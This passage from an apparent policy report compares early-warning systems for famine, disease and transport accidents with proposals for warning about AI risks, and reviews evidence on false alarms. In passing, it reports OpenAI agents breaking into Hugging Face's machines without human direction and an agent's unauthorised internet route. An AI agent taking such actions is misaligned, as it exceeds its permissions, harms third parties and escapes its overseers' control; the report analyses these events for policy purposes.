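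It is hard to point to a decision that the brief changed. OpenAI had already announced its new escalation rules on 26 August. A week after the brief, news came out that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI attributed this to its own tests. If the purpose was to influence diplomats, the timing was good. The panel timed the release for the week when world leaders gather in New York, and the Security Council met on AI two days later.

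The US government was best placed to act but among the least likely to listen. According to the Inquirer, a US representative said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that members had not been chosen transparently.

Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department had acted quickly on its own. In June it forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. They call this kind of intervention reckless and fear that the panel encourages more of it by portraying existing rules as inadequate. The panel cannot have prompted the June order, which came before its first report. But their fear is a serious argument against alarming briefs that don't recommend a response, since a government may choose a drastic one.

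The brief came far too late to warn about the Hugging Face intrusion. It may have been an early warning about training methods, whose worst effects could be years away, but the panel gave no estimate of timing, so nobody can say how early.

### The Carnegie proposal for two bodies

Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, predicted that one UN process would struggle to be both fast and politically accepted, so they proposed two bodies. Scientists and member states would write a broad UN report together over several years. Independent scientists would control a narrower annual report, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions. The scientists could then publish forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be tempted to bargain over if they helped write the report.

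Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against a purely technical panel led by scientists because they thought it might dilute attention to AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN then created something close to such a panel. The International AI Safety Report also continued, so there are now two scientist-led assessments on a roughly annual schedule and no report that governments approve.

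| | Carnegie's UN report | Carnegie's narrow report | The UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A wide range of AI risks and benefits | Risks of advanced AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
| Who controls the text | Scientists and member states | Independent scientists | 40 members serving personally |
| How often | Every few years | At least yearly | Yearly, plus briefs |
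| Who must issue an urgent warning | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The September brief is some evidence against the prediction, because a UN panel wrote about a frontier risk within weeks, faster than the narrow report Pouget and colleagues had in mind. Their worry about legitimacy looks sounder, given the American response.

Carnegie's plan would not have produced a warning in July 2026 either. It separates slow assessment from faster assessment, but even the faster report would synthesise existing research only about once a year. The trouble at OpenAI grew into a break-in within weeks. Pouget and colleagues recognised that scientists would need confidential data from companies, and suggested that trusted intermediaries collect it and remove sensitive details. Such an intermediary might be the first outsider to notice a dangerous pattern across several labs, but the proposal has it pass the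 data to the scientists and makes nobody responsible for alerting an official who could act.

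## What false alarms cost

Anyone whose job is to alert officials to dangers from AI will sometimes raise a false alarm. In the earlier worked example, a hold was no longer worthwhile once each false alarm cost a further 2.65, so the size of those further costs matters a great deal.

False alarms most obviously waste the time and money that people spend responding to them. The response can also injure people who were never in danger. Audiences may pay less attention to the next warning. The person who gave the warning may lose their reputation or job, and colleagues who see this may keep their own worries to themselves. Opponents can cite the mistake for years, even against warnings that have little to do with it. Lost trust is much harder to measure than wasted time and money, and researchers who have tried disagree about how much is lost.

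### Cancelled shocks

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes experiments in which volunteers waited for a strong electric shock, watching a clock that showed when it would come. The experimenters then cancelled the shock. When they threatened another, the volunteers' heart rate and skin conductivity indicated less fear than before. The drop was larger if the cancelled threat had seemed likely and if the new one resembled it. Telling people why the shock had been cancelled did not restore the threat's credibility.

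Because the experimenters controlled the threats, they could be fairly sure that the cancellation caused the drop in fear. But a person can be less afraid and still take cover. Breznitz studied protective behavior separately, giving volunteers a series of three warnings and three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss tested how 138 students responded to unreliable alarms. In later experiments, Bliss found that people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. If a quarter of alarms are real and people respond to a quarter of them, they ignore three real dangers in four. Under the cost-loss rule, they should respond to every alarm if the precaution costs less than a quarter of the loss it would prevent.

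### What tornado warnings show

Tornado warnings are good for studying the same effect outside a laboratory. About three in four US warnings are false, and researchers can check afterwards which ones were right because sheltering doesn't affect whether a tornado occurs.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different *false-alarm ratios*, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. The study controlled for how often tornadoes struck, how strong they were and how much notice people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. However, casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the study didn't account for.

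Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 residents of US counties soon after 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. Each additional ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds that a resident had taken any protective action, and about 39% lower odds that they had sheltered rather than done nothing.

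Yet most residents hardly noticed the false alarms. Most counties had a false alarm ratio above 50%, but 65% of residents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 meant "never". Their ratings did not predict their behaviour. It is hard to see how a ratio that people don't perceive could change what they do, unless it affects them through local broadcasters or neighbours.

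The result may also be due to chance. The survey had 804 respondents but only 17 events, so a few unusual counties could have produced it. Each county's ratio also included the year of the event. If that event's warning was false, it raised the ratio and gave residents less reason to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. They analysed 4,049 responses to four online surveys in 12 southeastern states. On average, respondents put the false-alarm ratio in their area at 39%, but the true figure was about 87%. The true ratio did not predict whether respondents had acted on a past warning. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take shelter at every warning remember the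 false alarms.

In one pair of surveys, the results are consistent with anything from a 3% fall to a 15% rise in the odds of acting for each ten-point increase in the true ratio. In the other pair, the range is from a 6% fall to a 13% rise. Both ranges make an 18% fall unlikely, so a lack of data does not explain the disagreement.

But Lim and colleagues relied on people's memory of a tornado that could have been years earlier. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and few people could tell a false alarm ratio of 85% from one of 95%. The analysis also held constant how accurate people thought the warnings were, which would hide part of the effect if false alarms discourage people by making warnings seem inaccurate.

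In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) report a large regional survey in which people who thought warnings were less accurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Their views of its accuracy partly reflected the actual record in their area. This is a plausible account of how false alarms could do harm, but the survey measured only what people said they would do.

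| | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | More false alarms went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breznitz | Cancelled electric shocks | Heart rate and skin conductivity | Less fear |
| Simmons and Sutter | Official records | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official records | Actions recalled within weeks | Less sheltering |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impressions | Stated response to an imagined warning | Less trust and less willingness to act |
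| Lim and colleagues | Official records and people's impressions | Actions recalled from any past tornado | No change (records); slightly more action (impressions) |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things, and fear, intentions, remembered actions and deaths need not change together. The casualty figures are the strongest reason to worry about false alarms, though the surveys are the best reason to doubt that ordinary households become much less careful. Lim and colleagues conclude that an undecided forecaster should issue the warning. They also note that demographics and false alarms together explained less than 20% of the variation in who took action. Other factors matter too, as in 1990, when US officials discounted a correct warning about Kuwait because they trusted Arab leaders more.

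Evidence from other hazards is just as mixed. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that frequent false alarms make warnings less effective over time at getting people to act in advance. Mackie (2011), in *Crying Wolf*, complains that disaster researchers call warning fatigue a myth and then describe people who have grown tired of warnings. One of these researchers, the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, first thought the effect was weak but later, writing about flu pandemics, treated it as a huge problem. Mackie later studied Australians in bushfire areas and found that fatigue did reduce their attention to warnings. But according to Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires*, fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell, whereas it should have risen if it simply built up with each warning.

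Most of these people were householders who hear a warning a few times a year. The counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues each had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. By contrast, guards at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, were dealing with hundreds of false alarms a month in July 2012, when three peace activists broke in and set off an alarm that the guards ignored. On-call staff at an AI lab are probably more like those guards than like the householders, so the reassuring results of the tornado surveys may not apply to them. A minister who hears two or three warnings a year is more like the householders.

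### Hawaii, 2018

At about 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to televisions, radios and mobile phones across the state. It told people to seek shelter immediately because a ballistic missile was on its way, and said this was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, according to *Ballistic missile threat inbound this is not a drill*.

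The Federal Communications Commission later found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill and one employee took it for a real attack. The employee had to confirm the alert in the software but did not need a colleague's approval. Hawaii's emergency management agency knew within minutes that there was no missile, and it cancelled the alert at 8:12. The cancellation stopped further transmissions but did not notify people who had already received the warning. The agency had no message prepared for a false alarm, so staff had to write one and check that they could send it through the same system.

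A second person could probably have stopped the alert in a few seconds, since others on duty knew about the drill. The agency has since required two people to approve an alert and prepared a correction in advance. Requiring a second approval adds little delay, unlike a review that lasts weeks, and would suit any AI warning office where one person can send a message to thousands of people. The slow correction was a separate failure, which happened because Hawaii had no quick way to withdraw an alert.

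The alert frightened people, and some stayed frightened. Nickolas Jones and a colleague analysed more than a million tweets by thousands of probable Hawaii residents and concluded that the fear a false alarm causes can persist, UCI News reported. The most anxious users calmed down faster than the less anxious ones (ISHN's *How we react to stress*). Tweets are a rough guide to feelings, and they can't show whether anyone would ignore the next alert. Some leaders predicted at the time that such mistakes would weaken future warnings, according to Policy Options.

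The agency fired the employee who sent the alert, and its head resigned. Some penalty may have been fair, but it could make the next person hesitate to send an alert.

### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected perhaps 200 others. The virus seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, head of the US Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and an expert advisory committee supported him. President Ford announced the programme in March, and vaccinations began in October.

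The pandemic never came. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the programme after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all, and about 30 people died. Ford was running for election that year, and critics suspected a political motive. The next administration removed Sencer in early 1977.

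Unlike the Hawaii alert, this warning had been through an expert committee, so consensus did not prevent the false alarm. The warning itself was not obviously a mistake, either. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, learned that the experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between about 2% and 20%. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, as the one in 1968 did, and vaccination would have saved half of them. Even if the chance was only 2%, vaccination would have saved an expected 1,000 lives, compared with about 30 lost.

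Neustadt and Fineberg's most useful criticism was that officials had decided too much too soon. In March they needed to order the vaccine, because making it took months, but they did not yet need to commit to injecting everyone. They also set no point at which they would reconsider. By October, the virus had not spread anywhere else, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. If that had reduced the chance of a pandemic to 0.1%, immediate vaccination would have saved an expected 50 lives and lost the same 30. Storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared would then have been better if doing so still saved more than about 40% of those 50 lives.

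Sencer defended the decision for the rest of his life, arguing that flu can cross a country before a vaccination campaign gets going. At the 2% chance experts gave in the spring, the same arithmetic supports him, since waiting would have been better only if it kept about 97% of the benefit. The programme's main weakness was that nobody revised the decision as the evidence changed. Ordering and storing vaccine was a kind of hold, though not an especially cheap one, since the whole programme cost about $135 million.

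### GPT-2 and later AI warnings

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor, accused the company of spreading fear and hype and making the work harder for other scientists to reproduce. Newspapers reported the company's caution as a claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. In August, two graduate students showed that outsiders could build a similar model for about $50,000 of computing, so withholding the original could not have kept the capability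 from a determined group for long.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 itself looks overstated, because no wave of abuse followed the full release. But OpenAI also presented the staged release as an experiment, meant to get the field used to thinking about misuse before models improved. Later models did make spam and impersonation much cheaper, so that part of the warning has held up better. The staged release did modest direct harm, since researchers waited nine months for a model that some of them could have rebuilt. The lasting harm was to OpenAI's reputation, because sceptics have cited GPT-2 ever since as proof that AI labs exaggerate.

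A clearer case is a 2025 working paper from MIT's business school, written with the company Safe Security, which reported that AI had powered about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks. The security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins dismissed the figure as absurd, and the school took the paper down that autumn. The claim was unsupported and concerned past attacks, so better review before publication would probably have caught it without delaying anything urgent.

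In November 2025 Anthropic reported the largely automated hacking campaign mentioned earlier. Some security experts thought the company had exaggerated, and complained that it had not published the technical details others needed to check its claims. Anthropic also had to correct a statement about how fast the system had worked. When a US senator cited the report as a reason to regulate AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that companies were using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence.

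Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction. This makes the general warning look reasonable, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic described its own case accurately. Anyone who had called the warning a false alarm at the end of 2025 would have judged too soon.

### Scoring a warning that worked

Distinguishing a false alarm from a warning that worked requires working out what would have happened if no one had responded. Weather forecasters can usually avoid this problem because people's responses don't affect whether a tornado arrives. In AI, precautions often affect the danger itself. If OpenAI's on-call staff had stopped the suspicious test run on 27 June 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face might never have happened. The only visible result would then have been a delayed test, and the staff might have looked overcautious.

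Mackie tells a version of Aesop's fable with the same problem. The boy sees a wolf, but the villagers make so much noise as they arrive that it runs away before they can see it. After this happens several times, they stop coming. The villagers can't tell this boy from the one in the better-known version, who is lying.

The problem also gives people who issue warnings a convenient excuse. Whenever the predicted harm doesn't occur, they can say their warning prevented it, and nobody can prove them wrong. Such a claim is credible only if they can point to something specific that the response changed, such as a flaw that engineers repaired or stolen credentials that they cancelled.

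Warnings about unlikely events are difficult to score even when nobody acts on them. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers call the boy an alarmist because no wolf appears, although his estimate implied a 95% chance that none would. If he is right about the 5%, there is a 60% chance that ten warnings in a row will come to nothing. The chance of such a run falls below 5% only after 59 warnings without a wolf. An office that issues a few serious AI warnings a year would need a decade or more to build up a record that long.

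Some harms also take a long time to appear. The sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 public alarms about technology from 1948 to 1971. He chose cases a generation old because knowledge about many of them had improved since then (Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*). An AI office can't wait that long to find out whether its warning threshold is too low.

An early warning body can get partial answers sooner about whether its alarms were false. If it writes down what it expects to happen, by when and with what probability, others can at least check whether its claims were specific. Testers can recreate the danger in isolation, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it replayed its July incident. Ending a precaution can also be informative, which is another advantage of reversible precautions. People learned more about GPT-2's dangers from OpenAI's full release of the model than from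 the nine months OpenAI withheld it.

None of these methods works well for a very rare catastrophe. If a lab delays a model that had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, then fixes the fault and releases it safely, later evidence is unlikely to show whether the delay was needed.

### The cost of a miss

Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service. An office that stays silent about a possible harm to protect its credibility may lose that credibility anyway if the harm turns out to be real.

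When the United States installed a new radar network, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths fell by about 45%. This drop is larger than the 12–29% rise in deaths that Simmons and Sutter associate with a higher false-alarm ratio. The comparison is rough because the radar also improved warnings in other ways, but it suggests that the benefit of warning people about more real tornadoes can outweigh a substantial loss of trust.

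In further work by Simmons and Sutter, tornado warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, but tornadoes with longer warnings killed more people than those with none. People may have decided after 15 minutes that the alarm was false. An AI warning that comes a year early could have the same problem, so whoever issues it would need to say how long the danger is likely to last and when they will review the evidence.

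The harm from a false alarm about AI depends heavily on how people respond. Pausing one test for a day does little harm, and a long run of mistaken pauses could do less harm than one break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The US government's June 2026 order, which shut down two Anthropic models for 18 days, was far more disruptive. The order wasn't necessarily a mistake just because the models came back, since officials may have learned something in the meantime, but a few unnecessary orders of that kind could turn companies and the public against the next one.

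Nobody seems to have measured whether officials or lab staff pay less attention to AI warnings after a false one, or whether labs report less after an unnecessary pause. Labs could study part of this with records they already have, by checking whether on-call staff respond more slowly to an alert after a run of false ones. Until someone measures these effects, nobody has a good basis for saying whether the real harm from an AI false alarm is above or below the 2.65 in the example.

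## Fields that already run two channels

Famine relief, disease control and transport safety each have a quick way to warn people and a slower way to establish what the evidence shows. These arrangements are old enough that researchers have checked some of the warnings and governments have tried to stop others.

### Two systems for famine

A famine in Ethiopia led the US government to create the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985. Its analysts work for contractors in more than 20 countries and use crop reports, food prices, weather data and migration records to forecast hunger about eight months ahead, according to GBH's *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025). They publish regular outlooks and also issue an alert when a shock is likely to worsen hunger so sharply that people will soon need food aid.

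The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), founded in 2004, works by consensus among about 20 organisations, mainly UN agencies and charities. In each country, a working group meets two to four times a year, debates the evidence in private and agrees on a phase for every district, from 1 (minimal hunger) to 5 (famine). The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) uses the same scale, but its own analysts choose the phase without needing other organisations to agree.

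The exception is the word "famine", which applies when at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food, 30% of young children are acutely malnourished and two in every 10,000 people die each day from hunger or related disease. Under the rules in FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), nobody may classify a current or projected famine until a committee of four to six independent experts has reviewed the case, which typically takes two to three weeks. FEWS NET can still warn before then. In *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* (2024), published that November, it wrote that famine would become the most likely outcome in the governorate unless much more food got in, and told decision-makers not to wait for the classification.

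A review also starts when a country's experts can't agree about a famine, according to Better World Campaign's *The IPC Famine Fact Sheet* (2025). Disagreement therefore sends the question to a small panel that works quickly, whereas in the Watch Committee it mostly led to vaguer wording.

### Two disputes over Gaza

In spring 2024 FEWS NET concluded that famine was under way in northern Gaza and asked for a review on 7 May. The committee received the documents on 10 May and reached its conclusion on 21 May, but neither side published until 4 June. Of the four weeks between the request and publication, the review took 11 days and arranging publication took 14.

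The IPC Famine Review Committee did not endorse the finding. Its *Review of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) IPC-Compatible Analysis* (2024) explains that FEWS NET left out commercial food deliveries and supplies to bakeries when it estimated that the food available in April covered 59–63% of what people needed. The committee included them and put the figure at 75–109%, possibly higher. It could not say whether there had been a famine, because nobody had recent survey data.

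In this case, review caught a problem that one team had missed. But the committee also told governments not to wait for a famine classification before acting. It published its objections on the same day as FEWS NET's analysis, so readers could compare the two.

In March the committee itself had projected a famine in northern Gaza by the end of May, but that forecast didn't come true either. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Gaza Strip, June 2024* (2024) found that the available evidence did not indicate a famine, since more food had entered than the committee had assumed and aid groups had expanded treatment. The March warning may have helped prevent one, in which case it was not a false alarm.

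The second dispute began on 23 December 2024, when FEWS NET issued an alert that a famine scenario was unfolding in North Gaza. It expected two to 15 people a day to be dying of hunger and related illness at some point between January and March. The next day the US ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, called the alert inaccurate and irresponsible. By 26 December FEWS NET had withdrawn the alert, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which funded FEWS NET, confirmed that it had asked for the retraction (Knickmeyer, 2024, *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*).

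USAID's complaint was partly technical. It had seen the alert before publication and had asked FEWS NET to resolve discrepancies, especially over how many of the 65,000–75,000 people thought to be in the area had fled. FEWS NET published without doing so, but wrote that its conclusion held even if only 10,000 people remained. Its forecast of deaths seems to allow for this, since the famine threshold of two deaths a day per 10,000 people means two deaths a day in a population of 10,000 and 15 in one of 75,000. The uncertainty still mattered, because the few trucks that got through would have provided more food per person for 10,000 people than for 75,000.

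Critics such as Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, accused the US government of protecting itself from embarrassment over its support for Israel. The published accounts don't settle the motive, but they do show that the objection came from the funder and an ambassador, whereas the review committee had issued its own alert in November. That alert warned of "an imminent and substantial likelihood of famine", according to the Jordan Times' *Famine looming in north Gaza*. Withdrawing the disputed alert was also a poor response to a doubtful population figure, which a correction could have fixed.

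FEWS NET said on its website that it would release a new version in January, according to Al Jazeera's *Retraction of US-backed Gaza famine report draws anger, scrutiny* (2024). Better data would have been hard to get. By 24 December, Israel had rejected 48 of the UN's 52 requests that month to reach the besieged areas (UN, *Noon briefing of 24 December 2024*, 2024). A ceasefire began on 19 January 2025 and much more food entered, so it's hard to judge whether the forecast was accurate.

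### Governments that turn a channel off

Later that January, President Trump's freeze on foreign aid took FEWS NET offline for the first time in its history. Parts of it returned in April, and the website returned at the end of June. Many of the analysts kept informally monitoring the countries they covered in the meantime, but any warnings they didn't share could not help anyone.

FEWS NET's recovery has been uneven. It has published nothing on hunger in Gaza since autumn 2025, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). In April 2026, FEWS NET's *Bay Bakool agropastoral areas face risk of Famine if gu rains underperform* (2026) identified a credible risk of famine in part of southern Somalia, but that summer its reports on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen stopped. The United States had already cut aid to all three countries. Jeremy Konyndyk,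 a former USAID official, thinks the government did not want its own system documenting the damage. The State Department cited shifting needs, priorities and costs, and promised on 31 August that reporting would resume in September.

The IPC can be silenced too, but by the governments of the countries where it works. Ethiopia expelled it in 2021 after the UN warned of a man-made famine there. Alex de Waal, a famine researcher at Tufts University, told NPR that the IPC depends on the host country's cooperation, which makes it easy for a government to manipulate the information. FEWS NET depends on the US government instead. While both systems were running, a government that wanted to hide a famine had to deal with both. In early 2025, neither was operating in Ethiopia.

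This is a stronger argument for two channels than speed, and it holds only if the channels have different funders and data sources. FEWS NET's web pages carry a notice that their contents do not represent the views of the US government, but this did not protect the December alert.

### Speed and accuracy

De Waal credits FEWS NET with alerting the world to Ethiopia's drought of 2016, when officials began moving food into place six months before the worst of it. Its warnings before Somalia's famine of 2011 were also timely and accurate, but decision-makers did not act on them. Donors greatly increased their aid only after the UN declared a famine that July, and about 260,000 people died. The donors had treated the consensus finding as the signal to act, which the review committee now tells them not to do.

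FEWS NET's forecasts are less accurate on average than its reputation suggests. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti et al., 2024) compared the forecasts with FEWS NET's own later assessments in 24 African countries and Yemen. The forecasts were right 78% of the time, while assuming that nothing would change was right about 76% of the time. In Somalia, where conflict and erratic rain make hunger hard to predict, the forecasts' accuracy fell to 57%.

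As with Finley's tornadoes, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well rare events are forecast. A better test is whether FEWS NET can foresee a new food crisis, meaning a district that rises to phase 3 or worse and stays there for two periods. *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (2021) reports that FEWS NET foresaw 66% of new crises and that 70% of its forecasts of new crises were correct. Under the cost-loss rule, a forecast that is right 70% of the time justifies most precautions, such as moving food closer to the people who may need it.

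*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two channels directly. In Somalia between 2017 and 2025, FEWS NET and the IPC largely agreed about current conditions, but FEWS NET projected emergencies and famines substantially more often. Both systems were only moderately accurate and tended to predict worse conditions than they later reported. FEWS NET's independent analysts were therefore readier to warn, as supporters of a separate channel would expect. However, the evidence covers only one country, and the two systems also use different methods.

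Some of this apparent exaggeration may arise because the later assessments are too low. Erin Lentz, Hope Michelson and colleagues studied nearly 10,000 IPC assessments from 33 countries in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025). A district enters phase 3, which signals an urgent need for help, when 20% of its people are in crisis. The researchers found suspiciously many districts just below 20% and too few at or just above it. Their own estimate, which averaged the hunger indicators the working groups had used, was 293.1 million people in crisis, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million.

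Aid officials had told the researchers they suspected the opposite, because working groups can attract more money by exaggerating. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks the groups know this and undercount when in doubt (UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*). The undercounting was worse where the indicators contradicted one another. Nobody can observe the true number, and an average of indicators is not obviously better than a local expert's judgement. Even so, this is stronger evidence than the complaints about the IPCC that consensus understates danger, because it rests on thousands of decisions rather than critics' impressions.

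### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes short notices called Disease Outbreak News, which its staff usually write after asking the affected country to verify the facts. For the most serious events, the director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The legal basis is the International Health Regulations, a treaty that also requires countries to report serious outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them.

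WHO used both channels in the first month of Covid-19.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's office in China picks up a public notice from Wuhan about cases of pneumonia |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information |
| 5 January | WHO publishes its first outbreak notice, on 44 cases |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
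| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and is divided; WHO declares no emergency |
| 30 January | The committee meets again, and WHO declares an emergency |

The notice came out 25 days before the declaration, so the separate channel was much faster, but its warning was much weaker. Relying on Chinese investigators, WHO reported no evidence of significant spread between people, and it advised against restricting travel or trade. A health minister who read the notice would have learned of the outbreak but found little reason to act.

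In May 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting. The panel wanted WHO to have the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks at once, without governments' approval, and to send investigators at short notice. The regulations require WHO to consult the affected country before it publishes, and they limit what it may make public before an emergency.

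The panel was just as critical of what followed the declaration. It called February 2020 a lost month, in which many countries waited to see what would happen. Declaring a week earlier might not have helped those countries.

The gap between the two channels had been longer during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. WHO published a notice about cases in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, 138 days later, when almost 1,000 people had died. Reviewers of the Ebola response proposed an intermediate level of alert, and in January 2020 the Covid-19 committee suggested exploring the same idea. Countries instead added a level above the ordinary international emergency, called a "pandemic emergency", through amendments that took effect in September 2025. The amendments did not give WHO an intermediate alert or the general power to publish that the panel had asked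 for, and the United States rejected them.

WHO has a clear rule for disagreements, which is that the Emergency Committee advises and the director-general decides. In July 2022 the committee split over mpox, with nine members against declaring an emergency and six in favour. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway and explained his decision publicly. This is close to single ownership, with the experts' views also on record. But the rule doesn't guarantee a declaration when the committee is divided. Tedros could also have declared an emergency on 23 January 2020, when the committee was split over the new coronavirus, and did not.

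### Transport accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. A full investigation often takes a year or more. If investigators find a danger that needs immediate action, the board can issue an urgent safety recommendation long before it knows exactly why the accident happened.

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. On 11 March, 41 days later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued an urgent recommendation that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ban helicopters from part of a route along the Potomac River when aircraft were using a particular runway. Helicopters could legally pass as little as 75 feet below landing aircraft, which the board called an "intolerable risk". The FAA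 had restricted the route within days of the crash, and it closed that section permanently three days after the recommendation. The board adopted its final report on 27 January 2026, 322 days after the urgent recommendation, and put much of the blame on where the FAA had placed the route.

The NTSB could issue its recommendation early because it did not depend on explaining the crash. 75 feet of separation was too little, whatever the pilots and controllers had done that night. An AI investigator could likewise recommend closing an agent's unauthorised route to the internet while researchers were still arguing about why the agent acted as it did.

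At the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the same board of up to five members votes on urgent recommendations and final reports. The two channels needed only a second type of document with a lower standard of proof, not a second institution. Members could come to regret an urgent recommendation and still be slow to abandon it, which a separate final reviewer would guard against. But the board more often disagrees with the regulator than with its own earlier recommendations. The NTSB can't order anyone to carry out its recommendations, though the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to them in writing within 90 days.

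The board's warning still came too late for the 67 people who died. Its investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, including 85 very close calls. The FAA already had these data, and anyone there whose job was to look for such patterns could have warned about the route years earlier. A quick channel that opens only after an accident is therefore a poor substitute for someone who watches near misses.

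The NTSB reports that most of its recommendations are adopted. That rate measures how persuasive the agency is rather than how often its urgent recommendations were right. None of the three fields provides a clean test of separating the two channels, because no one has run the same system with and without the separation.

### What carries over to AI

| | Famine | Disease | US transport accidents |
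|---|---|---|---|
| Who may warn | FEWS NET's analysts | WHO's staff | The NTSB's board |
| On what evidence | Forecasts from prices, weather, crops and conflict | Early reports, usually checked with the government | A danger found during an investigation |
| How fast, in the cases above | 28 days from review request to publication | 5 days to a notice, 30 to a declaration | 41 days to a recommendation, 363 to a final report |
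| Who reviews | A committee of four to six outside experts | An advisory committee of outside experts | The board itself |
| If they disagree | Both may publish their views | The director-general decides | The board decides; the regulator must reply |

The speed of these systems carries over least well to AI. OpenAI's agents spread through several groups of Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours, so even WHO's five days would have been too slow. These systems are better models for dangers that build up over weeks, such as the trouble inside OpenAI that showed signs from late May 2026.

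Famine analysts also agree on what a famine is, so they can dispute measurements such as how many calories reached northern Gaza. Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel, by contrast, do not share a definition of loss of control. Researchers could agree on a scale for AI incidents without knowing how likely the worst ones are, but they should expect some ratings to cluster just below any level that obliges a lab or government to act. Measurement also requires access. In the latest global report on food crises, 18 of 65 countries and territories had no usable data on acute hunger (Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*).

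Past events give famine and disease monitoring less of an advantage over AI than they appear to, because disasters are rare. The IPC made about 10,000 assessments between 2017 and 2023, and famine occurred in only two of them. WHO declared only eight international emergencies from 2009 to 2024. Famine forecasters learn mostly from ordinary food crises, then have to judge how far that experience applies to famine. AI evaluators could learn from near misses in the same way if labs recorded them consistently. They would find it harder to extrapolate from small incidents to catastrophes, because a new model may fail in ways that earlier ones did not.

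AI differs most from transport in legal access. NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, demand records and take the flight recorders, whereas METR examined what OpenAI agreed to show it. Anyone warning about AI is more like WHO in January 2020, relying for facts on the organisation with the most to lose from publishing them. The state laws on incident reporting give officials a short description of an event, but no right to investigate it as the NTSB does.

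## Ways to divide and connect the two jobs

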